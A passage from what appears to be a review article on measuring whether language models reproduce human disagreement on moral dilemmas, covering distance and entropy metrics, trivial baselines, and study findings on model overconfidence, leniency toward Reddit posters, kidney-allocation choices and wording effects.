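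Some of this pattern would appear even if a model's errors had no consistent direction. Human entropy is at its maximum on an evenly split dilemma, so an error toward either side makes the model look overconfident. When people are unanimous, any error makes it look too divided. The size of the gap therefore matters as well as its sign. A perfect model that answers 32 times would have an average gap of only −0.02 on an evenly split dilemma, so a gap of −0.5 would be strong evidence of overconfidence. The gap also has to be reported with a distance measure, because entropy ignores which side has the majority.

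Breaking results down in this way can change the conclusion about a training method. *SimBench* compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. On questions where people largely agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points out of 100. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and disappeared at about 80% of the maximum entropy, which for two verdicts is roughly a 76/24 split. On the most divided questions, tuning lowered the score. Part of the difference between tuned and untuned models may come from how their answers were measured, since *SimBench* used token probabilities for the untuned models and stated proportions for the tuned ones.

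### Beating a coin

A score means little until we know what a model could get without reading the dilemma. One baseline is to answer 50% every time, and another is to always give the dataset's average share of "acceptable" votes. A researcher can also calculate the score for knowing which side has the majority and always giving it 100%.

With two verdicts, the error from always answering 50% is the consensus score minus 0.5. In the most divided band of the Moral Dilemma Dataset, where consensus runs from 0.5 to 0.6, this error can't exceed 0.1. Russo and colleagues report average errors of about 0.34 for GPT-based models in the most divided dilemmas, and about 0.3 for a panel that pooled several models' verdicts. The models' errors were therefore at least three times as large as the error from always answering 50%. Noise can't explain this, because a model that matched human opinion perfectly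 would still have had an average error of about 0.10 with the same number of votes and answers.

The average error over the whole dataset makes the models' fit look better than it is. The five consensus bands are almost equal in size and their midpoints average 0.75, so always answering 50% would give an average error of about 0.25, as would always being certain of the majority verdict. Russo and colleagues report the same average error for the GPT-based models.

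A model that is less accurate than a coin (a constant 50/50 prediction) may still contain information about people's views. If people split 55/45 and a model gives the majority side 90%, its error is 0.35 and the coin's is 0.05, but only the model identifies the more popular side. Moving the model's shares toward 50% might make it much more accurate than the coin, but its unadjusted shares describe people's views less accurately than a guess made with no information.

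SimBench includes the coin in the score itself, where U is an equal share for every answer:

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(p, q) / TVD(p, U))

A perfect model scores 100, a model that gives every answer an equal share scores 0, and anything worse scores below zero. The formula is undefined when people are evenly divided, because the denominator is then zero, so *SimBench* divides by the average for the whole dataset instead. The best of the 45 models it tested in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. On the same scale, the GPT-based models on the Moral Dilemma Dataset would score about 0.

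How hard it is to beat a constant guess of 50% depends on the dataset. On the closely divided dilemmas that make up most of MoralMoments, that guess is never off by more than 0.2, so a model with an average error of 0.2 does no better than guessing 50% every time. The same average error would be respectable on dilemmas where people mostly agree.

The distance between models and people should be compared with the distance between people. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) reports a total variation distance of 0.49 between a group of models and human annotators on a detailed set of labels, compared with 0.45 between two groups of humans and 0.75 for randomized answers. On broader labels, which made the task easier, the models' distance fell to 0.32, but the distance between humans fell much further, to 0.19. Relative to human disagreement, the models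 therefore did worse on the broader labels, even though their distance from the annotators was smaller.

### Finding the dilemmas that divide people

The entropy correlation that Kohli used instead measures how well a model distinguishes divisive dilemmas from settled ones. When there are only two possible verdicts, researchers can replace entropy with the variance, p(1 − p), where p is the share of responses giving one of the verdicts. The variance is 0.25 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous vote. Researchers calculate it for people and for the model on each dilemma, then correlate the two sets of values. The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and is 1 if the model's variance rises exactly in line with the human variance.

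The correlation between human and model variances ignores the size of the spread. Suppose 50%, 70% and 90% of people accept three acts, and the model's shares are 97.4%, 97.9% and 99.1%. Each of the model's variances is a tenth of the human one, so the correlation is perfect. But nearly all the model's verdicts accept each act, even the one that divides people evenly, and its shares differ from the human shares by 28 percentage points on average. The correlation also fails to detect reversed verdicts. Ni and colleagues point out that shares of 0.2 and 0.8 have the same variance, though the majorities are on opposite sides.

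A small distance doesn't guarantee a good correlation either. In another example from Ni and colleagues, the human shares for two items are 33% and 40%. Predictions of 40% and 33% are off by 7 points on average, while predictions of 15% and 40% are off by about 9. Only the second pair of predictions, despite its larger average error, correctly ranks the second item as more divisive.

Kohli's experiments on training with many annotators show why both KL divergence and entropy correlation are worth reporting. As a cheaper alternative to collecting 100 labels per item, Kohli tried label smoothing, which trains a model on majority labels but adds the same amount of doubt to every item. At its best setting, smoothing cut the KL divergence between the model's predictions and people's labels from 0.226 to 0.175. But the entropy correlation stayed at or below 0.49 at every setting, about where it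 was without smoothing, so the model got no better at identifying which items people disagreed about. Training on the real label shares did better on both measures, with a divergence of 0.136 and a correlation of 0.64.

On the third of items that divided people most, the strongest smoothing had a lower divergence than the real label shares (0.143 against 0.167). On the clearest third, its divergence was more than twice as high as theirs (0.265 against 0.121). If a study had tested only divisive items, the model that hedged on everything would have scored better.

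Correlation is informative only when the dilemmas are a mixture of settled and divided ones. Ni and colleagues didn't calculate it for their set of closely divided dilemmas, where human variance hardly differs from one dilemma to the next. It would also be uninformative for most of MoralMoments.

### Ratings on a scale

When people rate an act from −4 to 4, a model that is one point off should score better than one that is seven points off. Total variation distance treats them alike. If everyone rates an act 3, a model that always says 4 and a model that always says −4 both have a distance of 1, the maximum. **Earth mover's distance** takes the order of the scale into account:

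EMD = Σ |Pₖ − Qₖ|

Here Pₖ and Qₖ are the shares of human and model ratings at or below point k, and the sum runs over the points of the scale. The result is the average number of points the ratings would have to move for the distributions to match. On this scale the result can range from 0 to 8, and the two models score 1 and 7.

A measure can account for the order of the answers and still ignore the spread of human responses. For the Social Chemistry rules, Galarnyk and colleagues counted the steps on the scale between a model's answer and the most common human one. If 26 of 50 annotators choose "about 50%" and the other 24 choose "over 90%", a model that answers "about 50%" gets a perfect score, just as it would if all 50 had chosen that answer. Galarnyk and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not capture this variation.

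Earth mover's distance doesn't account for whether a difference in moral ratings crosses from condemnation to approval. Going from −1 to 1 does, while going from −4 to −2 only softens the condemnation, but both count as two points. Variance and entropy have the same limitation. Suppose everyone condemns one act, with half rating it −4 and half −1, while people take opposite sides on another, with half rating it −1 and half 2. Both acts have a variance of 2.25 and an entropy of 1 bit.

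The **Opposition Index**, which Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, proposed for ratings of offensive language, separates these cases:

index = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

The three terms are the shares of ratings at the low end, at the high end and in the middle. The index is 0 when either end has no ratings, and 1 when ratings divide equally between the two ends with none in the middle. If negative ratings count as low and positive ones as high, the first act above scores 0 and the second scores 1.

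To use the index, a researcher must decide where the middle of the scale begins. The index also doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so a split between −1 and 1 scores the same as one between −4 and 4. It is unstable with few raters, too. If one of five raters gives a stray high rating, perhaps through carelessness, the index rises from 0 to 0.4. Researchers should therefore report it alongside earth mover's distance.

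Zhang and Çöltekin trained small models to predict how people would rate online comments. The predicted variance correlated moderately with the real variance (about 0.3 to 0.45), but the predictions bunched in the middle of the range. Where the human index was close to 1, the models predicted about 0.4. Some of this shortfall is unavoidable, because with around five raters, some comments reach a high index by chance. Even so, this is another case where predictions correlated with human disagreement but differed far too little between mild and severe disagreement.

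### What to report

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a November study of whether a statement follows from a text or a picture, is a good example of current practice. It reports total variation and Jensen-Shannon distance as well as the correlation between human and model uncertainty. For moral dilemmas, a study should also show the direction of the errors and how a trivial answer would have scored. A reasonable minimum is:

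- the average total variation distance, next to the scores for always answering 50%, for always giving the dataset's average shares, and for a perfect model with the same number of votes
- the average squared gap, corrected for sampling noise, or cross-entropy if the model's probabilities are available
- the distance and the signed entropy gap for each consensus band, using separate votes to sort the dilemmas
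- the correlation between human and model entropy, if the dilemmas range from settled to divided
- for graded ratings, earth mover's distance, and the Opposition Index for both people and the model

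## Everyday dilemmas: where models are more certain than people

On everyday dilemmas, the models tested usually give more uniform verdicts than people do. In the fullest comparison, Russo and colleagues put their rewritten Reddit dilemmas to ten models, collecting one answer per human vote. They also pooled the models' answers into a panel. The table gives the average gap between the model and human shares of "acceptable" verdicts.

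| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| o1 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| o3-mini | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Mistral Large | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| DBRX Instruct | 0.34 | 0.38 |

The main results use temperature 1. Russo and colleagues report an error of 0.25 for OpenAI's three GPT-based models and 0.28 for the three Claude models, although each Claude model's score is slightly higher than that. Two other methods did no better than simply asking a GPT-based model. Telling a model to answer as a forum user of a particular age and gender gave an error of 0.29, and inferring users' age, gender and politics from where they had posted on Reddit gave 0.27.

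The models came close to the votes when at least 90% of voters agreed, but their errors grew as agreement fell. On the most divided dilemmas, the errors reached about 0.34 for the GPT-based models and 0.30 for the panel.

### How sticking to one verdict produces this pattern

Suppose a model always gives the verdict most people favor. Its error on each dilemma is 1 minus the consensus score, which is about 0.05 where 90% to 100% of voters agree and about 0.45 where only 50% to 60% do. The error is about nine times as large on the divided dilemmas, even though the model follows the same rule in both cases.

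The GPT-based models were not quite this rigid, since their error on the most divided dilemmas was 0.34 rather than 0.45. If their answers were at least as lopsided as the votes, an error of 0.34 means that they gave their favored verdict roughly 80% to 90% of the time, compared with about 55% for people. The error is an average, so it could also come from a mixture of dilemmas on which a model always gave the same verdict and others on which it split its answers. Russo and colleagues report that even the best models often defaulted to a single dominant verdict on these dilemmas.

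### Errors of spread and errors of direction

A model can err in spread, by being too certain, or in direction, by leaning toward the wrong side. If people split 60/40 in favor of refusing to pay the brother's tuition, a model that splits 95/5 leans the right way but has too little spread. A model that splits 40/60 has the right spread but leans the wrong way, and one that splits 5/95 makes both errors.

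The temperature 0 results allow a rough estimate of how much each error contributes, assuming a model at this setting gives the same verdict every time. A model that always sided with the majority would have an average error of about 0.25, all from lack of spread. GPT-4o-mini's error was 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 0.41, so siding with the minority added about 0.09 and 0.16, respectively.

Siding with the minority adds 0.5 to a model's error on an average dilemma. If the models did this equally often in every consensus band, GPT-4o-mini did so on about 18% of dilemmas and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on about 32%. The true rates are probably higher, because models are more likely to pick the less popular side when people are closely divided, where doing so adds little error. By this estimate, lack of spread was a larger problem for both models than siding with the minority, but the latter was still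 substantial.

Every model's error was lower at temperature 1 than at temperature 0, by between 0.03 and 0.12. The models' answers therefore varied at least somewhat at temperature 1, and this variation brought them closer to the votes.

A model's verdict can also go in the same direction as people's but be too strong or too weak. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of two OpenAI models with 940 people who rated 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's average ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the situations. A high correlation shows that a model ranks acts in roughly the same order as people do, but it doesn't show much about how harshly the model judges them.

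### Leniency toward the person telling the story

The models' clearest systematic error on the Reddit forum's posts is leniency toward the poster. *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2025) tested five models on 847 of the forum's top-rated posts. The forum had ruled against the poster in 454 of them and in the poster's favor in 393. The table shows how often each model agreed with the forum.

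| Model | Forum blamed the poster | Forum cleared the poster |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.8% | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 69.2% | 86.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.5% | 87.0% |
| Qwen 3 | 55.9% | 84.7% |
| o4-mini | 50.9% | 89.3% |

Excluding ties, a majority of the five models cleared 36.0% of the posters the forum had blamed, but blamed only 9.9% of those it had cleared. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception, making both kinds of mistake about equally often. When the models read the posts in Chinese translation, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 became much more lenient toward posters the forum had blamed.

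Li and colleagues removed ambiguous and contested posts, so their results can show which way model verdicts differ from people's, but not whether models are too certain about dilemmas that divide people. The posts date from 2018 to 2025 and were popular, so the models may well have seen some of them in training. Even so, o4-mini cleared about half of the posters whom the forum had blamed.

Much of this leniency probably comes from the models being given only the poster's side. When Russo and colleagues rewrote the posts as neutral summaries, the models' extra error on posts where people had condemned the narrator almost disappeared. Results on the short scenarios used by Dillion and colleagues, which don't come from someone asking to be judged, also support this explanation. The average ratings from GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-3-32B were not significantly harsher or more lenient than people's.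 GPT-3.5 was harsher than people on the older scenarios.

Models may be more lenient in ordinary conversation than in tests that demand a verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models 1,200 forum stories, many slightly edited. The models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases when they had to choose from a list of verdicts, but in 9.2% when they received only the story, with no instructions. Many of these free-form replies offered support or practical advice instead of blame. The sample deliberately overrepresented blameworthy narrators relative to the forum, so the drop is more informative than either percentage. Another model classified the free-form replies, which adds some error, but two people who checked a sample agreed 89% of the time on whether a reply blamed the narrator at all.

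Not every model is lenient. Shaw and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 gave an average probability of 6% to the verdict that the poster was in the wrong, while two small open models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, gave it 47% and 49%. Qwen's figure fell to 22% when the prompt also contained neutral text unrelated to the dilemma, so its harshness was not stable across prompts.

### Models agree with themselves more than with one another

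Models disagree so much partly because they lean in different directions. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, asked seven models to give one of the forum's five verdicts on each of 10,826 posts from late 2022 and early 2023. Each model judged every post three times, except GPT-4, which did so twice. The researchers took the community's verdict from the comment with the most net upvotes.

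One poster refused to go into a store to buy emergency contraception for her 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety. The top comment blamed the poster, as did GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 sided with the poster, GPT-4 and Mistral blamed no one, and Gemma blamed both sisters. Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose this post partly because it produced so many different verdicts, but disagreement was common across the set.

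They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which falls below 0, the level expected by chance, when verdicts systematically disagree.

| | Other party wrong | Poster wrong | Alpha with itself | Alpha with Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 76.4% | 17% | not measured | |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 12.7% | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 88.1% | 7.3% | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Claude Haiku | 86.9% | 8.3% | 0.89 | 0.17 |
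| GPT-3.5 | 55.3% | 31.3% | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.8% | 14.7% | 0.41 | −0.03 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1% | 79.2% | 0.37 | −0.29 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% | 0.71 | −0.52 |

No two models had an alpha above 0.33 with each other, which is lower than the least consistent model's agreement with itself. Some of this self-consistency comes from the study's low temperature settings, but they cannot explain the disagreement between models, because they only make each model repeat its own most likely verdict.

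GPT-4 sided with the poster about as often as Reddit did (75% against 76.4%), but often in different cases, so their agreement on individual posts was low (alpha = 0.34). Similar totals across a dataset are therefore weak evidence that a model matches people on individual dilemmas.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also compared the number of models, out of seven, that gave each verdict with the share of commenters who gave it. The more models sided with a poster, the larger the share of commenters who did too, on average. They conclude that the models collectively approximate the Reddit consensus. The result shows that disagreement among the models is a useful sign that people disagree about a post. But it is an average over many posts, so it doesn't establish that when four of the seven models side with a poster, four-sevenths of people do too.

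### Newer models are just as repetitive

Most of those seven models are now very old. In their follow-up, van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B on 2,939 posts from early 2025. They asked each model for 15 verdicts on each of 200 randomly chosen posts from this set, then calculated the entropy of its answers as a fraction of the maximum possible with five verdict options.

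The averages were 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude, 0.093 for Qwen and 0.157 for DeepSeek. A model that gives one verdict 14 times and a different one once scores 0.152. DeepSeek's average is therefore about what it would score if one answer in 15 differed on every post. GPT-4.1 would get its average if one answer in 15 differed on 28% of posts and none differed on the rest.

These figures exaggerate how certain the models are at ordinary settings, because the study used a temperature of 0.4. A model that splits 80/20 between two one-word verdicts at temperature 1 will split 97/3 at 0.4. The study shows that these models repeat their verdicts, but it did not compare the spread of their answers with the spread of human votes.

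The models still disagreed with one another. Any two gave the same verdict on between 63% and 77% of posts. Individual models were more consistent across runs, with GPT-4.1 giving the same verdict all three times on 96% of posts and DeepSeek on 87%.

A model's certainty was also partly specific to one wording of a story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had another model edit the posts without changing the underlying conflict. Trivial edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as rerunning the unedited post. Retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3%. A model can therefore give the same verdict 15 times to one version of a story and a different verdict to another, which sampling only one version would not reveal.

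None of the studies in this section tested a model released in 2026, so we don't know how large the gap is for current models.

### Whose guesses the models come closest to

A model that favors one answer may be closer to some groups of people than to others. Galarnyk and colleagues looked for such differences when they had 11 models estimate how much the public agrees with the Social Chemistry rules. They measured the number of steps, from 0 to 4, between a model's answer and the most common human answer.

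The best results came from prompts that explained the answer options in a table. With these prompts, Snowflake's Arctic and Llama 3.1 405B averaged about half a step from the most common answer, and GPT-4o averaged 0.9 steps. The format of the prompt could matter more than the choice of model. Llama 3.1 8B was 0.8 steps away with a plain prompt, 2.5 when the prompt described the options in ordinary text, and 1.3 when it used a table.

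Galarnyk and colleagues then repeated the comparison for separate groups of annotators. All 11 models were closest to people under 40, to people who had never married and to people without children. Nine were closest to annotators with a bachelor's degree. By income, eight were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, while GPT-4o and both Gemini models were closest to the lowest earners, those earning under $30,000. The paper concludes that models tend to align with younger, wealthier adults, though the income result is less consistent across models than the age result.

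The evidence is thin for either claim. There were only 100 annotators, so some groups must have been small, and the most common answer in a small group can depend on one or two people. The study compared all 11 models with the same annotators, so their similar results are not independent confirmations. The annotators were also guessing how many people would agree, so the study may show that the models' guesses resemble those of young adults, but not that the models share young adults' moral views.

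Agreement was low in both groups but higher among the models, with an alpha of 0.11 to 0.16 depending on the prompt, than among the annotators, with an alpha of −0.03. This is compatible with the weak agreement between models on Reddit posts, which was measured against each model's agreement with itself.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

People facing a hard choice may disagree with one another and may also be unable to decide. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested models for both in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, using earlier experiments in which people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney.

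The first test had 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, alcohol consumption or number of dependents. Each model chose between the patients in each pair 60 times at temperature 1. On average, 17.3% of people chose the less popular patient in a pair. The models went against their own usual choice much less often, from 0.2% of the time for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The average consensus score was 0.83 for people and between 0.94 and 0.998 for the models.

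Even at temperature 2, GPT-4o chose the same patient in all ten runs for 12 of the 14 pairs. On two of the 14 pairs, GPT-4o and three other models nearly always chose one patient at temperature 1 but always chose the other at temperatures 0 and 2. Temperature alone should not reverse a preference and then restore it, so something else probably differed between the runs.

The models also sometimes sided against the human majority. When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models mostly agreed with the majority. When the patients differed only in number of dependents, Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to favor the one with fewer, while most people favored the one with more. In a separate set of scenarios, the models closely matched people when one patient was better placed in every respect. But in several of the scenarios that divided people, most models preferred the patient most people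 had rejected.

Dickerson and colleagues then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it fairly evenly across the scenarios, while the models used it in very few. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, but much less often than people. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "I need more information" or other ways of not choosing made little difference overall.

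Models could be just as uniform when they chose the coin. When each question came in a fresh conversation, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the coin for one pair of patients who differed only in drinking, and Gemini 1.5 Pro always did so for two such pairs. A model that always chooses the coin expresses indecision, but its verdict distribution is as concentrated as that of a model that always picks the same patient. To match people, it would have to choose each patient and the coin about as often as they do.

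### Does repeated sampling understate what models know?

The main objection to these findings is that counting a model's answers is a poor measure of what it knows about human disagreement. Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-5 described the spread of people's moral ratings much better when it estimated the proportions than when it gave 500 ratings of its own.

Dickerson and colleagues reply that they are not treating a model as a population. They argue that if one system advises many people, it matters whether its answers are distributed as people's judgments are. This is a good defense of using repeated sampling to test what users receive. It does not show that models lack information about the disagreement, because researchers in the kidney and Reddit studies never asked the models to estimate how people had divided.

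Models appear to have some information about which dilemmas are hard. In the 2025 study by Sachdeva and van Nuenen, the four larger models gave more consistent verdicts across repeated runs on posts where more commenters agreed with them. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva later examined the written reasoning of three models, which rechecked or reconsidered their conclusions in 46% of cases. When one model did this on a story, the others did too 85% of the time. The models agreed on the verdict in 82% of the stories that prompted the least reconsideration, but only 25% of those that prompted the most. The researchers did not check whether people also disagreed about these stories, but the models' reasoning contained signs of difficulty that a single verdict leaves out.

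The objection therefore defeats the claim that these models can't represent moral disagreement, but several narrower conclusions survive it:

- **The verdicts themselves are too uniform.** This is a claim about the answers models give, and better estimates of public opinion would not change those answers.
- **Most of the tested models are too lenient toward Reddit posters.** The 847 posts had clear community verdicts, so the models' mistakes there were not caused by a failure to reproduce a split.
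- **The tested models seldom express indecision about kidneys.** A model needs only one answer to choose the coin, so this finding does not depend on treating repeated answers as a population.

The size of the gap on everyday dilemmas is less certain. Russo and colleagues compared votes on the original posts with verdicts on third-person summaries. Later work found that third-person retellings change many verdicts, which suggests that some of the error came from this mismatch. Earlier comments also influence later voters, which probably has the opposite effect, making the models look less overconfident than they are.

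## Where people agree and models are split

A model can look divided on a question without being uncertain about it. Suppose a researcher asks whether a man who shut the door on a salesperson behaved acceptably, and swaps the order of the answers "acceptable" and "unacceptable" in half of the prompts. A model that always picks the first answer will say "acceptable" exactly half the time. People largely agree about this case, so the model counts as falsely divided, even though it chose every answer by its position.

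Balancing the order is still good practice. If "acceptable" always came first, the same model would seem certain that the man did nothing wrong, which is no more informative. But an average over both orders can't show where a split came from, so researchers also need to report each order separately:

| | "Acceptable" first | "Acceptable" second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that always picks the first answer | 100% | 0% | 50% |
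| Model with a mild pull toward the first answer | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Model that is evenly split in either order | 50% | 50% | 50% |

### Measuring how much of a split comes from the wording

The same comparison works for different wordings of a question. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, the study that introduced MoralChoice, measured two things for each scenario. One is the average entropy of a model's answers within a single form of the question. The other is a consistency score, which is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the forms. If every form has equal weight, the two add up exactly:

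entropy of the averaged answers = average entropy within a form + (1 − consistency)

All three models in the table have 1 bit of entropy after averaging. For the model that always picks the first answer, the whole bit comes from inconsistency between the two orders. For the evenly split model, it all comes from uncertainty within each order. The model with the mild pull has 0.88 bits of uncertainty and 0.12 bits of inconsistency.

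Small samples make this distinction harder to measure because they make the answers within each form look too uniform. Scherrer and colleagues collected five answers per form on their clear scenarios. With that few, a model evenly split on all six forms would appear to have about 0.14 bits of inconsistency when it had none.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, use variance instead. They calculate how much a verdict's share varies between wordings and subtract what sampling noise would produce:

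variance due to wording = variance of the observed shares − p̄(1 − p̄)/n

Here p̄ is the average share and n is the number of answers per wording. Suppose five wordings, with 100 answers each, give shares of 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. The variance of these shares is 0.10 and the noise term is 0.0025, so nearly all the variation comes from the wording.

Libert and colleagues tested nine frontier models as agents in three simulated jobs. In one, an agent monitoring a chemical leak had to choose between intervening and obeying an instruction to wait for legal review. Paraphrasing a scenario without changing its facts changed the share of one verdict by up to 99 percentage points. Both actions in these scenarios were defensible, so the result shows how much wording can affect verdicts, but not how often models split on cases where people agree.

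### The early evidence from MoralChoice

MoralChoice was the first large test of whether models are less certain about hard moral cases than easy ones. Scherrer and colleagues gave 28 models all of its low-ambiguity and high-ambiguity scenarios. They asked the models to choose A or B, repeat the preferred action, or compare the two actions, and they presented the actions in both orders, which made six forms of each question. They sampled each form at temperature 1, matched the answers to actions with a set of rules, and averaged the results across the six forms.

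Scherrer and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the question forms equally is a choice, because nobody knows how often real users phrase questions in each way. They also scored a form as 50/50 if a model gave no valid answer to it, which could make a model seem morally divided when it isn't. For example, a model that always chose the commonsense action on four forms but couldn't follow the instructions on the other two would score 83%.

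On the clear scenarios, most models strongly favored the commonsense action. The main exceptions were six of the smallest models, which were uncertain for two different reasons:

- **OpenAI's text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001** gave firm answers to each form, but their answers changed with the order and the template.
- **Google's flan-t5-small and two small BLOOMZ models** from the BigScience project were fairly consistent across forms, but uncertain within each one.

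On the ambiguous scenarios, most models were close to evenly split, but seven, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, had clearer preferences, equivalent to about an 80/20 split. Averages alone would have made these two groups look alike.

The label "low ambiguity" is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because it reflects the majority judgment of only three annotators on whether one action was clearly preferable. Even if only 70% of people thought one was, at least two of three annotators would say so 78% of the time. In one scenario with this label, a basketball player can exaggerate a fall to win a free throw, and at least seven models strongly preferred exaggerating. A larger poll might well find that people are divided about this too.

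### Later models on the same scenarios

*Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) reran MoralChoice and found that many models were by then almost perfect on the low-ambiguity set, where the scenarios are clear. On the high-ambiguity set, changing the type of question made their answers much less consistent.

Newer models are also more decisive about the ambiguous scenarios. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on 302 of these scenarios, using the same six forms with ten answers each. For 19 of the models, the median probability of choosing the action that breaks a moral rule was below 50%. Most developers' newer releases tended to fall below 25%. The near-even splits of 2023 were therefore partly due to the models of the time, not just the scenarios.

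Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 scenarios. They classified the human and model results as for breaking the rule, against it, or ambiguous (40% to 60%). GPT-4o-mini matched people best, but its class was the same as theirs on only 13 of the 20 scenarios.

This study left out the low-ambiguity scenarios, so it can't show whether newer models split where people agree. But in the Reddit results, the models that Russo and colleagues tested came close to the human votes when at least 90% of voters agreed. It therefore seems uncommon for larger models to be severely split where people agree, at least when the question is simple and the wording stays the same.

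### Changing the narrator

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tried eleven changes on their Reddit dilemmas, including the trivial edits and third-person retellings, and collected 129,156 judgments from four models. The table groups the trivial edits as surface edits. Changes of narration include the third-person retellings and first-person retellings without the forum's usual language.

| Model | Verdict varied across three runs of the original | Verdict changed after a surface edit | Verdict changed after a change of narration |
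|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% |

Surface edits probably have a small effect of their own, most clearly for GPT-4.1, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that they have no more effect than rerunning the model. The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the rerun column counts a post as varied if any of three runs differs, which is more likely than one new run differing from the usual verdict. With two verdicts, a single rerun would differ only a third to two-thirds as often, or on roughly 3% to 6% of posts. The effect of narration is far too large for rerun variation to explain, whichever way it is counted.

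Changing the instructions altered verdicts about as often as changing the narration did. On 100 unedited posts, 22.8% of verdicts changed when the prompt asked for the explanation first and the verdict second. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions, changed 22.5%.

Across all the edits, models changed a verdict of "no one is at fault" 54.0% of the time and "everyone is at fault" 50.6% of the time, but "the other party is at fault" only 8.9% of the time. Of these changes, 42% were minor because they didn't alter whether the narrator was to blame.

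The entropy of a model's verdicts on the original post also helps predict which verdicts will change. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva calculated entropy from 14 runs and used a separate run as the reference verdict. The correlation between entropy and the rate of changes ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71, but the figures with a separate reference run are safer. The predicted chance of a change was 15% to 25% when entropy was 0.05 of its maximum, and 35% to 55% when it was 0.4 of its maximum.

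This link suggests that not every change is an error. Some stories may be hard enough to leave a model nearly tied between verdicts, and a small edit can then change its verdict. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva didn't compare the changes with how divided the commenters were, so we can't tell how many involved posts on which people agreed. They also didn't ask people to judge the retold stories. Ending a post with "Am I the asshole?" suggests some humility, so human readers might also judge the writer differently if that question were removed.

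### Answering "no" to both questions

Someone who approves of an action should answer "yes" to "Do you approve?" and "no" to "Do you oppose?", but models often give the same answer to both. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, studied this over 1.35 million trials, using 20 moral dilemmas and ten recent models run in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning.

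For each dilemma, let p₊ be the chance that a model endorses an action when "yes" means endorsing it, and p₋ the chance when "no" does. Huang separates the model's moral leaning from its attachment to a word:

leaning = p₊ + p₋ − 1

pull = p₊ − p₋

A model that always answers "no" has p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1. Its leaning is 0, which looks like perfect moral balance, but its pull of −1 shows that the balance is an artifact of giving the same answer every time.

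Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to this with reasoning switched off. Its average pull was −0.91, although Huang had fewer complete sets of answers than planned. Huang also swapped the printed order of "yes" and "no", and attributed −0.70 of the pull to the word "no" and −0.21 to a preference for the last option. With reasoning on, the total was 0.70 closer to zero.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna had a less visible bias. Its pull on yes/no questions was only −0.08 without reasoning, so an ordinary check would have missed the bias. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, its pull was +0.42 toward affirming whatever the question proposed. Averaging the "approve" and "oppose" versions removes this bias from the leaning, but researchers who ask only one version will mistake it for a moral view.

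These pulls matter most when a model is nearly undecided. Huang describes the pattern with a logistic curve, σ, which turns any number into a probability:

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s)

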